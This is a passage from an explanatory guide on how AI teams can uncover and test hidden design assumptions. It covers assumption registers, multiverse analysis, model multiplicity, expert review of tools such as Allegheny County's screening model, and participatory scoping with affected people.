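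The researchers first showed videos of the cards and the library to 30 designers, who rated their usefulness at 6.47 out of 7 but their own likelihood of adopting them at 5.57. Most did not want to leave their usual software to use a separate website. Twenty-one also objected to the sliders for scoring each value numerically. "What's the difference between a 5 and a 6 on Trust?" one asked. The researchers dropped the sliders, added the map and moved everything into FigJam, an online whiteboard that many designers already use.

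The researchers then watched 12 designers use the new version for about 45 minutes each. One was sketching an app that tells students to take a break when it detects stress. Pairing the autonomy card with another made the designer see that the app took away students' choice in the name of helping them, so the designer restructured the whole idea. Another had planned a personalised news feed for each resident of a neighbourhood, and added a shared feed after wondering whether residents who each see a different version of the neighbourhood are really living together. A register needs hidden assumptions like these, and the designers found them while their plans were still easy to change.

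Designers who saw the harm cards in the first ten minutes made an average of 3.26 substantial revisions, compared with 1.84 for those who saw them later. This is weak evidence for thinking about harm early, because the study did not randomly assign designers to see the cards early, and those who did had more of the session left in which to revise. The figures are also best treated as rough, since whole-number counts from fewer than 12 people cannot average exactly 3.26 or 1.84. The study did not include a comparison group without cards. The cards don't cover training data, so a team that uses the toolkit will have to add its own questions about it.

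### Letting an AI system help with the list

A team can now get a list of assumptions from a language model in seconds. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *AI LEGO* that such help can increase the number of problems a team notices. In their web tool, a developer describes the plan stage by stage, answering prompts about things such as the task, data and proxies. A product manager and a designer then review each stage with a checklist whose first question is whether the problem itself is ethical. They can also describe a person whom the system might affect, and GPT-4 writes what might worry that person.

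Wu and colleagues tried this with 18 practitioners in six teams, on projects adapted from real AI incidents. The reviewers found an average of 5.6 potential harms with the full tool, compared with 1.9 with a shared document and a standard table of harms. Two raters who did not know which tool each harm came from judged those from the full tool somewhat more likely to occur, but no more severe. Their first severity scores agreed only weakly (0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement), so they could have missed a modest difference in severity. Current models are far stronger than GPT-4 and would probably suggest more harms. A team can also use the stage-by-stage questions without a model by copying them into its register as headings.

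But the model has its own built-in assumptions. In *How Designers Envision Value-Oriented AI Design Concepts with Generative AI* (Sinlapanuntakul, Dangol and colleagues, 2026), 18 designers each chose one value from a list of ten and spent 20 minutes designing an AI product around it, with help from tools such as ChatGPT. Several worried that the tool was steering them. One, who wanted to support human creativity, said, "I couldn't tell where my own values ended and ChatGPT's began". Another wondered whether letting ChatGPT make too many decisions would lead to a product that made too many decisions for its users.

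The researchers saw designers accept the tool's suggestions too early in 13 of the 18 cases. The suggestions sounded expert and seemed to match the chosen value, so the designers had little reason to doubt them. One designer admitted afterwards that the list had made them feel they had explored the alternatives when they hadn't. Designers who made themselves pause before accepting a suggestion found more problems.

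Efficiency was the most popular value, and Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues take this as a sign that the AI tools designers use every day have narrowed their imagination. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because the designers picked their value before they used the tool, and efficiency is an obvious choice when the task is to invent something that helps designers with their work. No group did the task without AI, so the study did not measure how far the tool influenced designers. The worry about steering rests on what designers said they felt and on some observation.

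If members write their own entries before they open an AI tool, they can see what it adds and notice when it changes their minds. The tool is then most useful for criticizing the team's entries, for example by proposing alternatives to choices that the team thought were obvious. Letting it write the reasons is riskier. A model can produce a plausible reason for a threshold of 0.2 as easily as for 0.5, and a reader of the register could not tell that nobody on the team had held it. Cambo and Gergle recall that the researchers who proposed datasheets, short documents on how a dataset came about, advised against automating them because filling them in was meant to make people reflect.

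### How the exercise fails

The most common mistake is probably writing entries that are too vague. For example, "We assume the data are representative" doesn't specify what the data should represent or how the team could find out that they don't. A more useful entry would be "We assume that readings from 2023 and 2024 resemble next year's, although the hospital has since opened a stroke unit." Someone can check that, and the stroke unit's doctors may already know it is false. A quick way to test an entry is to ask two team members separately what would make the team reconsider it. If their answers differ, the entry needs rewriting.

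Some entries are precise but safe to admit, such as that the model will make mistakes or that the team would have liked more data. These are true of every project and embarrass nobody. Checking the column for rejected alternatives is a good way to spot them. If none of the alternatives in a register would have required more money or time, or ended the project, the team has probably written down only what it was comfortable admitting. The entry on the extra night nurse passes this test because the director of nursing could read it and cancel the program.

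Positionality statements, in which researchers or developers describe their own backgrounds, often don't discuss the choices those backgrounds might have affected. The one by Sadek and colleagues mentions two women and two men from North-Eastern Africa and Southern and Western Europe, their disciplines, and their shared interest in responsible AI, but does not link any of this to a decision in the study. The selection of toolkits was an obvious decision to discuss, because the researchers narrowed 63 toolkits down to two, one of which came from Nokia, and two of the four researchers worked at Nokia Bell Labs. The article lists their employer and explains the selection step by step, so nothing was hidden, and the choice may have been sound. But readers have to make the connection themselves. A more useful statement would have named the choice, said how the researchers' position might have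 influenced it, and described what they did about it, much like a register entry.

Even a frank and specific list may have no effect. In a dissertation on the three-theory method, Bednar reports that participants stayed optimistic about the technologies they had analysed and largely ignored the critical arguments they had written themselves. More prompts or better cards would not have helped, because they had already identified the problems. The hospital's register offers some protection against this, because each entry belongs to a named person with the power to act on it, and a count of unanswered alerts can force people to reconsider the program even if everyone still likes it.

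## How to test which assumptions change the outcome

A register can run to dozens of entries, more than a team has time to debate, and many will make little difference. To find the ones that matter, the team can change each choice and see whose result changes. This takes only a *pilot dataset* of a few hundred past cases or, if there are no data yet, a *paper model*, which is a spreadsheet that roughly estimates how many people the system would flag and how often it would be wrong.

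### Changing one choice at a time

The team first sets a baseline by picking one option for every choice. It then changes a single choice, reruns the model, and lists the people whose results change. Suppose the hospital's baseline program flags 20 of 200 past patients (the figures are invented). Averaging vital signs over half an hour instead of an hour replaces one of those 20 with another patient. Training the model on doctors' judgements of who declined, instead of on transfers to intensive care, replaces nine. The programmers can settle the averaging themselves and note it in the register. The definition of decline needs open discussion, because it affects which patients a nurse will visit.

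The team has to compare which patients each version flags, because all three flag 20 people and may be equally accurate. Similarly, when the ACLU retrained the Allegheny tool without probation records, its accuracy barely changed, but it labelled noticeably fewer Black households high risk.

### How the cost of a missed error changes the answer

Some choices also affect whether the team should build anything. Suppose a benefits office receives 1,000 applications, of which 30 contain serious errors, and is considering two rules for deciding which to investigate. Rule A catches 18 of the errors and wrongly flags 97 sound applications. Rule B catches 12 and wrongly flags 39. Rule A therefore misses 12 errors and rule B misses 18. If a wrong investigation costs 1 and a missed error costs r, the totals are

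cost of A = 97 + 12r

cost of B = 39 + 18r.

Investigating nobody misses all 30 errors and costs 30r.

| Cost of a missed error (r) | Rule A | Rule B | Investigate nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 109 | 57 | 30 |
| 4 | 145 | 111 | 120 |
| 12 | 241 | 255 | 360 |

Rule A catches six more errors than rule B but leads to investigations of 58 more people who did nothing wrong. If a missed error is r times as bad as a wrong investigation, the two rules are equally good when 97 + 12r = 39 + 18r, which gives r = 58/6, or about 9.7. Rule B is therefore better when r is 4, and rule A is better when r is 12.

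The last column matters for deciding whether to build. If r is below 3.25, neither rule is better than investigating nobody. A team that picks the most accurate option has implicitly set r at 1, and by that standard the office should investigate nobody, since 97 per cent of applications are sound.

As with the threshold rule for a single patient, the team can't get the ratio from the data, so it has to state one and defend it. It would need to say, for example, whether payments stop during an investigation and what an undetected error costs the office. Its members don't have to agree on an exact figure. If their answers range from 4 to 8, they can choose rule B, but if the answers range from 6 to 15, their disagreement still affects which rule to choose. They should also repeat the test on another batch of applications, because the flip point depends on only six errors. If rule A had caught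 16 errors instead of 18, the ranking would have flipped at 14.5.

### Testing choices together

Changing one choice at a time can miss effects that appear only when several choices change together. *Multiverse analysis* tests every combination of the defensible options. Psychologists developed it to check how much their findings depended on how they had processed their data. With ten choices of two options each, testing every combination takes 1,024 runs, compared with 11, including the baseline, for varying one choice at a time.

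Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, applied the method to fairness, using American census data. The models predicted which people under 65 with incomes below $30,000 had public health insurance. The researchers varied nine choices, such as whether the model could use race, whether to group ages into bands, and where to set the cut-off, and trained a model for each of the 61,440 combinations. Each model's score was the largest gap between any two racial groups in its rate of true or false positives, from 0 (no gap) to 1 (the widest possible gap).

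The fairness scores covered the whole range from 0 to 1 and were only weakly correlated with accuracy (0.19). The range somewhat exaggerates the differences, because a useless model that gives everyone the same answer scores a perfect 0, and some racial groups were so small that a few people could push a score towards 1. But even models that performed about equally well differed widely in fairness.

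The most influential choice was how to split the data into training and test sets, which few teams would think to put in a register. It explained 37.5 per cent of the variation in fairness. The cut-off explained 8 per cent on its own and another 31 per cent in combination with the split. A cut-off that singled out a tenth of the people gave the least fair models when the training and test sets had the same share of insured people, but on average the fairest models with any other split. A team that tested only the cut-off could have found this one to be the least fair or the fairest, depending on the split it used. Simson and his co-authors do not claim that the split will matter as much in other projects.

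A small team can get most of this information from a random sample of the combinations. When the researchers used 1 per cent of them, about 600 models, their estimates of how much each choice mattered correlated at 0.996 with those from the full set. The ranking of the minor choices was unreliable, but that is acceptable for a team that wants to know what to discuss.

They then tested each model in 28 ways without changing the model itself. For example, they used only people in Los Angeles, or merged all minorities into one group. For 94.5 per cent of the models, changing the test moved the fairness score by at least 0.9. One model scored 0.638 when they tested it on everyone with each group separate, and a perfect 0 under another method. A team should therefore decide how it will measure fairness before it sees any scores.

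Multiverse analysis shows which choices affect the outcome, but someone still has to make them. In *Preventing Harmful Data Practices by using Participatory Input*, Simson, Draxler and colleagues (2025) asked visitors to a music website to make eight choices from the insurance task, and collected usable answers from 534 sessions. Of 16,352 possible models, the most popular came close to the best available balance of performance and fairness. However, respondents split almost evenly over which measure of fairness to use. On the question of which racial groups to keep in the training data, the second most popular answer was to keep only white people. A vote like this can narrow the options, but the team still needs to examine the reasons behind the answers.

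### Equally accurate models that disagree about people

Even a team that has settled every entry in its register could end up with any of several models. These models can be about equally accurate and still give the same person different results, which is called *model multiplicity*.

Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, built two models to help a selective American university review applications. The models were built the same way, except that one learned from one year of past decisions and the other from two. In tests they ranked applicants about equally well, but they placed 73.2 per cent of 19,545 new applicants in different tenths of the ranking.

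The researchers randomly chose which model's score admissions officers saw for each applicant. When the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. This is reassuring, but it does not rule out an effect of about one point, which would be sizeable because only about 4 per cent of these applicants got in. The officers also read essays and references, and no score automatically admitted or rejected anyone. Applicants would not have these protections at an office that rejects everyone below a certain score.

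Models can also disagree much less often. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to assess the risk that a prisoner will reoffend and return to prison. They trained 78 similarly accurate replacements and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. On average, two models agreed on 91 per cent of people. All 78 agreed on nearly 70 per cent, and most of the rest were close to the cut-off. Agreement was higher than in the admissions study partly because these models sorted people into two groups rather than ten.

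Equally accurate models can agree much less than this. If r out of K models are wrong about a person, r × (K − r) pairs of models disagree about that person. Suppose 78 models are each wrong about 35 per cent of people. If their errors are spread as evenly as possible, about 27 models are wrong about each person, so 27 × 51 = 1,377 of the 3,003 possible pairs disagree, and average agreement is about 54 per cent. The Catalan models agreed much more often because they tended to be wrong about the same people, even though they weighted the facts about each prisoner quite differently. But they were all the same kind of model and used the same records, so models from separate teams might agree less.

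Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the models produces, on the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant. Compared with a typical single model trained on the same records, this rule cut the share of non-reoffenders wrongly labelled as likely to reoffend from 43 to 28 per cent, but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17 to 31 per cent. A hospital might prefer the opposite rule and alert a nurse if any model predicts a decline, because an alert is meant to help the patient. It could also make no prediction when the models disagree and leave the case to a doctor. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports that combining medical models in this way reduced conflicting predictions and improved accuracy. Each of these rules favours some people over others, so the team's choice belongs in the register.

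### When an AI agent makes the choices

A team that hands its analysis to an AI agent may never see most of these choices, because the agent fills in whatever the request leaves open. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) describes a teacher who asks an agent for the price of aquarium tickets for 50 children and six adults. The agent finds a price that matches the aquarium's website, but that price is for state residents, and some of the children live out of state. Checking the agent's steps would not help a teacher who did not know that residence affects the price.

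The researchers proposed showing users the paths an agent could have taken but didn't, and tested the idea with 48 people who knew some statistics. Participants considered two questions, such as whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs. Each question had nine defensible analyses, with results ranging from negative to positive. For one question, participants saw a single analysis, always the one with the highest or lowest result. For the other, they saw either three analyses or all nine. They stated their beliefs before and after seeing the analyses.

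Seeing the alternatives changed their judgement. The researchers measured how far people moved towards an extreme result on a scale where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means adopting it completely. The average was 0.28 lower when people saw several analyses, and their final beliefs were closer to the middle of the nine results. They spent over two minutes longer on the task and found it more demanding. Surprisingly, seeing contradictory results hardly widened the range of answers they considered plausible. Showing nine analyses instead of three seemed to have little extra effect, although the groups were too small to be sure.

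The experiment probably overstates the benefit in ordinary use, because the single result was always an extreme one. A middling result would have misled people less. People also wrote the specifications for the nine analyses, and an agent might produce a worse set of alternatives. Still, when the researchers asked participants what they would try next, only six of the 48 named a specific alternative model or control variable, so a team probably can't rely on its members to question an agent's defaults unaided.

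Agents can also help reveal choices a team has left unstated. Bertran and colleagues suggest giving many agents the same written specification and comparing their results. They tried this with one human team's specification from the study of football referees. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's own, so the details missing from the specification made little difference. At the hospital, widely scattered results would show that the register was missing something important.

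Miao and colleagues' experiments showed that a stated belief can bias an agent's analysis. They use a similar method to check a finished result. Their *m-value* is the probability that another plausible analysis of the same data would give a result at least as extreme. Among the human teams' analyses of immigration and public support for social programmes, 13.5 per cent were in the most extreme 5 per cent of the range of agents' results. That may be a sign of selective reporting, but people may also analyse data differently from agents.

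### Alternatives that nobody lists

All these tests depend on which alternatives the team chose to list, and a team that leaves out an awkward option will get a reassuring result. Agents can extend the list, but Bertran and colleagues warn that the agents may share blind spots from their training data. It helps to ask someone who opposes the project to add options before the first run.

A large set of results is also easy to misuse. With 61,440 models and 28 ways of testing each, a team could almost certainly find a combination that looks fair, then present it dishonestly or believe it by mistake. Simson and colleagues advise against simply picking the combination with the best fairness score. They recommend publishing the complete results alongside the system, so that readers can see whether the chosen model is typical or a lucky exception.

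The goal is the hardest thing to vary. All the models in the insurance study predicted who had public coverage, so none could show whether the money would be better spent on helping people to enrol. *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues, 2023) extends the analysis to the choice of target, which would let the hospital compare models that predict transfers to intensive care with models that predict doctors' judgements. But every model would still predict declines. The code can't represent hiring an extra night nurse, so the hospital has to estimate separately how many declining patients the nurse would reach, and at what cost, and compare that with its best model.

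## How to consult experts before the design is fixed

The hospital can calculate which patients each version of its program would flag, but not whether a nurse who gets an alert at three in the morning can do anything useful. To find that out, the team has to ask people who know the work. It must decide whom to ask, when, what to show them, and whether they may advise against building the program.

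### Five kinds of expertise

Each kind of expert tends to notice some assumptions and miss others. For the hospital, the differences might look like this:

| Expert | Likely to catch | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care doctor (domain) | Transfers are a poor measure of decline because they depend on free beds. | What nurses do between an alert and the doctor's arrival. |
| Night nurse (front-line practice) | Staff skip readings for patients who are sleeping well. | Patterns that show only across thousands of patients. |
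| Lawyer | The hospital may need permission to reuse old records. | Choices that are legal but unwise, such as a careless threshold. |
| Social scientist | Staff write less about patients who speak little English. | The medical cost of a late alert. |
| Ethicist | The threshold puts a price on a missed decline, and nobody has defended it. | Errors in the team's own description of the program. |

Two reviews in Allegheny County illustrate how much a reviewer's field matters. Some years after launching its tool for screening reports of neglect, the county planned a second tool, Hello Baby, to find parents of newborns who might need extra support. In *Ethical Report Concerning Predictive Modelling in the Allegheny Babies and Families Project*, Veale (2019), a technology policy researcher, noted that a family new to the county would have no records, so the model could not identify its needs.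 He recommended a second route into the programme, based on health workers' judgement, but left its design to others because it was outside his expertise. In *Hello Baby Ethical Review*, Daro (2019), a researcher on child maltreatment, started from the conflict between child safety, healthy development and parents' autonomy.

Front-line workers can contribute even if they know nothing about the technology. *Embedded Ethics in Practice* (Willem, Fritzsche and colleagues, 2024) reports that in a German project on robots for older people, nursing students with no experience of robotics suggested uses the researchers had not thought of.

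### When to ask and what to show

A good time to consult experts is after the team has drafted its assumption register and a paper model, but before it has trained anything it would be reluctant to discard. The team should show them the goal, the register with its rejected alternatives, a few real cases, and an estimate of how often the program would be wrong.

That estimate matters because a task may require better performance than a model can deliver. In *AI Mismatches*, Saxena, Jung and colleagues (2025) give the example of speech recognition, where a few mistakes are acceptable in a voicemail transcript but not in a court transcript. From 774 cases, 261 of them harmful, they developed seven charts to help teams compare the performance a task needs with the performance they can realistically expect. They applied the charts to six case studies themselves, so the study does not show whether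 product teams would foresee more problems by using them.

The hospital could make the same comparison by asking its nurses how many alerts in ten must be right for them to keep answering. At a threshold of 0.2, only about one in five patients just above the cut-off will decline. If the nurses would stop answering alerts at that rate, the threshold the medical director chose to protect patients could leave them unprotected.

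The team should also tell experts in writing whether they may say "do not build". Veale's first recommendation was that the county keep looking for ways to reach families without algorithms. Experts can give such advice without having a veto. *Embedded ethics* (McLennan, Fiske and colleagues, 2022) suggests that the lead developer could keep the final decision, as happens with ethics advice in hospitals. But if experts may only suggest improvements, the team can't present their approval as support for the project.

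### Domain experts as data collectors

Many AI teams use domain experts mainly as a source of data. *The Deskilling of Domain Expertise in AI Development* (Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan, 2022) reports interviews with 68 developers who built AI for places with few resources. The developers gave experts, such as farmers and radiologists, repetitive, standardised tasks for creating datasets. When the data were poor, developers blamed the experts for being lazy, corrupt or non-compliant, and tried to discipline them. Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan argue that experts should help create both the datasets and the models. Their interviews cover only the developers' side and one type of setting. However, *What Makes An Expert?* (2024), a review of machine-learning research, also found that researchers ask experts for a narrow range of knowledge, often after others have set the project's direction.

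Even when developers respect experts, the way they collect input can limit what the experts contribute. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) describes a project in which developers valued the experts' input and the experts wanted to take part. But the experts had to type short responses into a simulator, and they felt that these could not convey their deeper reasoning about teaching.

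Suppose the hospital's data scientist finds gaps in the 3 a.m. readings and asks the head nurse to enforce the schedule. The data would improve, but if nurses skip those readings because sleep helps patients recover, the program would depend on waking people who are well. The team would have learned this by asking why the gaps were there.

### A single outside review: the Allegheny case

In the simplest format, an organisation sends a description of its system to one or two experts, who write a report. This is cheap and can leave a public record, but the experts depend heavily on what the organisation sends them.

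Allegheny County commissioned such a review of its first screening tool from Tim Dare, a philosopher at the University of Auckland, and Eileen Gambrill, a professor of child and family studies at Berkeley. The county asked them to review the planned design and explore general ethical questions. Dare and Gambrill (2017) based their comments in *Ethical Analysis* on two papers by the tool's developers, so they were judging a design that others had already worked out. The county's Department of Human Services likewise says that "the resultant model" went to ethical review before the county began using it.

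Dare and Gambrill argued that the tool should be judged against the alternatives, because screeners were already deciding which families to investigate and making mistakes. They thought it mattered for consent that the county would score families only after someone reported a concern, instead of scoring every child at birth. They recognised that racial bias could affect the records, as it does in policing, but were less worried about it here because a high score would lead to a closer look and an offer of help. They concluded that using the tool was ethically appropriate, subject to their recommendations, and that a decision to pass over the most accurate way of predicting risk would itself raise serious ethical problems.

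Dare and Gambrill also found it hard to conceive of an ethical argument against the most accurate instrument. The earlier benefits office example provides one, because the rule that made more mistakes was still the better choice if missing an error was bad enough. Accuracy also depends on what a model predicts, and Dare and Gambrill did not discuss whether repeat reports and foster placements were good measures of harm.

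The Allegheny County Department of Human Services agreed with Dare and Gambrill's conclusions in its *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2017) and quoted the sentence about accuracy. It gave staff three hours of training that covered the score's limits, restricted who could see scores, and hired two outside organisations to evaluate the tool. But Dare and Gambrill had also asked for protocols on using information about relatives who were not the main concern of a call, and the county's reply contains none. The county said that consent and the use of relatives' information were not relevant concerns, because it already held the data and screeners could already look at them.

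The later ACLU audit questioned several choices that the review had accepted or left unexamined. Dare and Gambrill described but did not discuss the rule of showing a household's highest score, accepted the use of court and health records in general, and did not mention features that mark a family permanently. The audit also objected to their claim that predictive tools are more accurate and transparent than any alternative.

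The comparison is a little unfair, because the ACLU had the county's data and studied a later version of the tool. Dare and Gambrill's case for comparing the tool with existing practice has also held up fairly well, since racial gaps in the county's decisions later narrowed. But they did not examine each design choice, and a register that listed rejected alternatives would have made that easier.

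A review can also come earlier, when a researcher can still change the research question. *ESR* (2021) describes a multidisciplinary Stanford panel that gives AI researchers feedback on ethics and social effects as part of the process for awarding grants.

### Rounds of anonymous judgement

Experts who meet in one room may defer to the most senior person. The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, avoids this by keeping answers anonymous. Each expert answers the same questions alone and gives reasons. A coordinator sends everyone the range of answers and the reasons, and the experts answer again. The process usually takes two or three rounds.

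Suppose the hospital asks five experts how many false alarms they would accept to catch one decline, and they answer 3, 4, 4, 5 and 19. By the threshold rule, these answers imply thresholds from 0.25 down to 0.05. The average answer is 7, which gives a threshold of 0.125 that none of them wanted. The experts' reasons are more useful than the average. If the person who answered 19 works with stroke patients, for whom an hour's delay can mean permanent disability, the team has uncovered its hidden assumption that one threshold suits every ward.

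The Delphi method has two weaknesses. Experts answer only what the coordinator thought to ask, so the first round should include an open question. Repeated rounds encourage agreement, even when a dissenter is right, so the team should keep the first answers. There seems to be no published test of whether Delphi exposes hidden assumptions in AI projects.

### Ethicists in the team

McLennan and colleagues propose *embedded ethics*, in which an ethicist works with the developers from planning to release and meets with them regularly, whether or not anyone has seen a problem. Regular meetings are sensible because a team that calls an ethicist only when it notices an issue gets no help with the issues it has missed. At the start, the team agrees on who makes decisions and how to handle disagreements. The ethicist has to say which ethical theory each piece of advice rests on and why that theory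 suits the project. Jeantine Lunshof has worked in a similar way for years at Harvard's Wyss Institute, where she attends lab meetings and helps draft research protocols.

Willem and colleagues later turned the proposal into nine tools, including interviews, observation and workshops, based on seven health projects at the Technical University of Munich. In one, an embedded researcher observed neuroscientists working with patients who had brain implants, and saw a need for plans for what happens to an implant when a trial ends. In another, a team building software to advise on medical dilemmas realised it should consider a patient's quality of life after treatment as well as life expectancy. A check of chest X-ray models showed a larger performance gap between men and women among older patients, which put older women at a particular disadvantage.

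These are real discoveries, and the first two concern assumptions about what a project should take into account. But Willem and colleagues report on their own work and have no comparison projects, so nobody knows how much the engineers would have found alone. The approach is also expensive, since they recommend at least one full-time post for the whole project. They advise teams with less money to involve an ethicist only in particular phases. Scoping is probably the best choice, because the ethicist can still question the project's goal at that stage.

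Experts can find it harder to oppose a team they work closely with. McLennan and colleagues acknowledge that embedded ethicists may face people with far more power, and mention Timnit Gebru's departure from Google. They think enforcement, such as regulation or certification, will sometimes be needed to stop embedded ethics from becoming a public-relations exercise.

### Facilitated workshops

Google's *moral imagination* programme takes one or two days of a team's time. *Engaging Engineering Teams Through Moral Imagination* (2023) describes an early version with four steps. *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration* (Lange, Keeling and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version, which has three phases. Before the workshop, facilitators talk to someone on the team and write a story about the team's technology in the future. Participants then play people such as users, regulators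 and attackers, and describe how the technology looks to them. Next, they discuss which values are at stake, whose interests the technology affects, what they are responsible for and what they are unsure about. Finally, they write commitments to add to their project plans. They may also question whether they are solving the right problem and drop some of their aims.

Between 2019 and 2025, facilitators ran more than 70 of these workshops for about 1,000 people. Lange and colleagues have not formally evaluated the outcomes, but they used notes, interviews and observations of ten workshops to identify 24 ways a workshop can go wrong. In one workshop, the lead facilitator made a mistake about the system's architecture, and several engineers visibly withdrew until a colleague with more technical knowledge corrected it. In another, a senior manager presented the ethical considerations as justifications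 for decisions already made, while junior staff kept quiet. The facilitators began collecting written answers before anyone spoke, and by the afternoon the junior engineers were challenging the manager.

Workshops whose commitments went into the team's planning documents showed signs of lasting attention, while those that ended in general discussion usually had little visible effect afterward. This evidence is useful but tentative, because the follow-up was unsystematic, the teams had volunteered, and the researchers all worked for Google during at least part of the study. Lange and colleagues also report that facilitators win engineers' trust partly by connecting ethics to the team's goals, which can make those goals harder to question.

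### Warning signs

A team that picks its own experts may pick people likely to agree with it. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services lists Irene de Haan of the University of Auckland, Dare's university, as part of the tool's development team. The advocacy group NCCPR (2022) criticised the review on these grounds. Dare had also published a broadly favourable analysis of predictive modelling in child protection before the review. Neither fact shows that his judgement was biased, and his earlier work made him an obvious choice. Still, the county could have added a reviewer known to be sceptical.

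Another warning sign is a brief that takes the goal as given. An expert asked "How can we make the alerts fair?" is likely to give advice on alerts, but could suggest hiring a nurse if asked "How can we reach declining patients sooner at night?"

The third is advice that gets no written reply. The county handled this well with its second tool. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Response to Independent Reviews of the Hello Baby Predictive Risk Model* (2020) answers each of the reviewers' specific recommendations in an appendix. A written reply doesn't oblige a team to follow the advice, but it lets others see what the team rejected and why. Each answer can also go into the register.

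### Questions that expose an assumption

General questions such as "Do you have any ethical concerns?" tend to get general answers. The hospital could ask its experts these instead:

- What would you do with this budget if you couldn't buy or build any software?
- When did a patient's record last give you the wrong picture?
- What do staff do at night that the official procedure leaves out?
- Which would be harder to explain to a family, a missed decline or a night of needless alarms?
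- Which of our choices would a colleague who disagrees with you change first?
- What result would make you tell us to stop?

The team should ask experts the question about the budget before showing them the program, because an expert who has seen the program may find it harder to imagine doing something else.

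## How to scope a project with the people it will affect

*Affected people* are those whose lives a system changes, whether or not they use it. In *participatory scoping*, they help define the problem and influence whether and how the team builds the system. The hospital's doctors and nurses can tell the team what happens after an alert, but only a patient can say what it is like to be woken at three in the morning for a check that finds nothing wrong.

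A team that imagines what affected people would say, instead of asking them, may guess wrong. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes surveys that tested such guesses. Researchers asked more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain whether they would rather have a human official or an AI system decide a claim for welfare benefits. The official would take longer, for example eight weeks, while the AI system would have a 5 to 30 per cent higher risk of wrongly rejecting the claim. People who received benefits turned down the AI system significantly more often than people who did not.

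Some participants had to answer as they thought the other group would. Non-recipients overestimated how much recipients would trust the AI system, even when they could earn a bonus for guessing accurately. Recipients were better at guessing non-recipients' views. Telling people they could appeal to a human official raised their trust only slightly.

The participants were not developers, and their choices were hypothetical. But few people who build welfare software live on benefits, so most developers probably belong to the group that guessed badly. The surveys can't show whether recipients are right to distrust AI, since that depends on the system.

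### Informing, consulting and sharing the decision

A team can *inform* affected people by telling them what it will build, *consult* them by asking for their views and then deciding alone, or *share the decision* by giving them a power it cannot ignore, such as a vote or a veto. The hospital could hand out a leaflet about the alerts, ask a panel of former patients to comment on the threshold, or agree that no ward will use the program until the panel approves it. Asking what will happen if people say no is the quickest way to tell which of these a team is offering.

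*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) uses a longer scale. At its far end, people own the design process, so they also decide how the group makes decisions. The scale draws on Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder" of citizen participation, which describes how much power citizens really have over public decisions. Delgado and colleagues do not think every project should aim for ownership. Informing people is also honest if the decision is already final, as long as the team doesn't call it consultation.

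*Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) traces participatory design to the 1970s, when Scandinavian trade unions and researchers worked together on how to introduce computers into factories and offices. Workers feared that computers would replace or deskill them, and strong unions gave them influence over the outcome. A patient panel has no such backing, because the hospital that sets it up can also close it.

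### Five steps for the hospital

The hospital's team could work with patients in these steps:

1. Find out who is affected. The assumption register already names who gains and who loses. The team can add to the list by following an alert through the ward, from the patient to the person in the next bed and the relative who gets a phone call. It should also ask each of them who else ought to take part.
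2. Choose a form of participation and write down what participants can decide. The hospital might write: "The panel can stop the project, and it will choose the threshold. The hospital sets the budget. We will answer all other recommendations in writing within a month." This goes into the invitation, so that people can judge whether taking part is worth their time.
3. Pay people and brief them. A briefing should express errors as people, such as how many of 20 alerts would wake someone who was well.
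4. Ask about the problem before showing the program. A former patient might say that the worst part of the night was pressing the call button and waiting. Answering the button faster might then be a better project than predicting declines.
5. Return with a revised plan, and say what changed and what did not.

Community members' pay has to cover the cost of attending as well as the meeting itself. For *Co-Producing AI*, Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) held workshops in Montreal with 20 researchers, practitioners and civil-society advocates. One participant said monthly meetings would work "only if the budget covers childcare and travel for community members". Others wanted the communities that live with the results to make the decisions, so *Co-Producing AI* includes a community veto in its proposed process.

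The last step matters because people change their minds as they learn. Delgado and colleagues interviewed a researcher who was designing a system for sharing out resources. A participant might start out wanting resources close to home, then begin to care about poverty in other areas after comparing many pairs of options. Many participants ended up with quite different priorities, so a single survey at the start would have recorded views they later dropped.

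### The Situate AI Guidebook

Public agencies can start from the 132 questions in *The Situate AI Guidebook*, which are designed for deciding whether to go ahead with a proposed AI tool. Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2024) developed them over eight months with 32 people from four American public agencies and three community advocacy groups: seven agency leaders, seven developers and analysts, seven front-line workers and 11 community advocates. Participants suggested their own questions before seeing anyone else's, which kept earlier suggestions from influencing later ones.

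The questions fall into four groups:

| Group | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goals and intended use | 52 | Which biases of its own does the agency bring to the decision? |
| Societal and legal considerations | 38 | "Can we agree on a definition of fairness and equity in this context?" |
| Data and modelling constraints | 18 | "Has the definition of the data changed over time?" |
| Organisational governance | 24 | "Do we have the mechanisms to monitor whether the tool is having unintended consequences?" |

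After imagining that the tool works perfectly, the team can ask one of the best questions for finding hidden assumptions: "What additional problems might this create elsewhere in the system?" At the hospital, perfect alerts might send more patients to intensive care than it has beds for. A developer at one of the agencies recalled that leaders had wanted a model to find fraud where nobody suspected any. The idea seemed to the developer like "this cool thing we could do", but the model would have produced more referrals than the agency could investigate.

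The process has four stages. A facilitator first picks the topics and the people to invite. The group then discusses selected questions, such as the 19 recommended ones on goals, while the facilitator records disagreements and questions nobody can answer. Next, the facilitator writes a report with a recommendation, the reasons for it, the remaining tasks, and the main counter-arguments with the group's replies. Finally, the agency publishes the report, holds public meetings and opens an online forum for anonymous comments.

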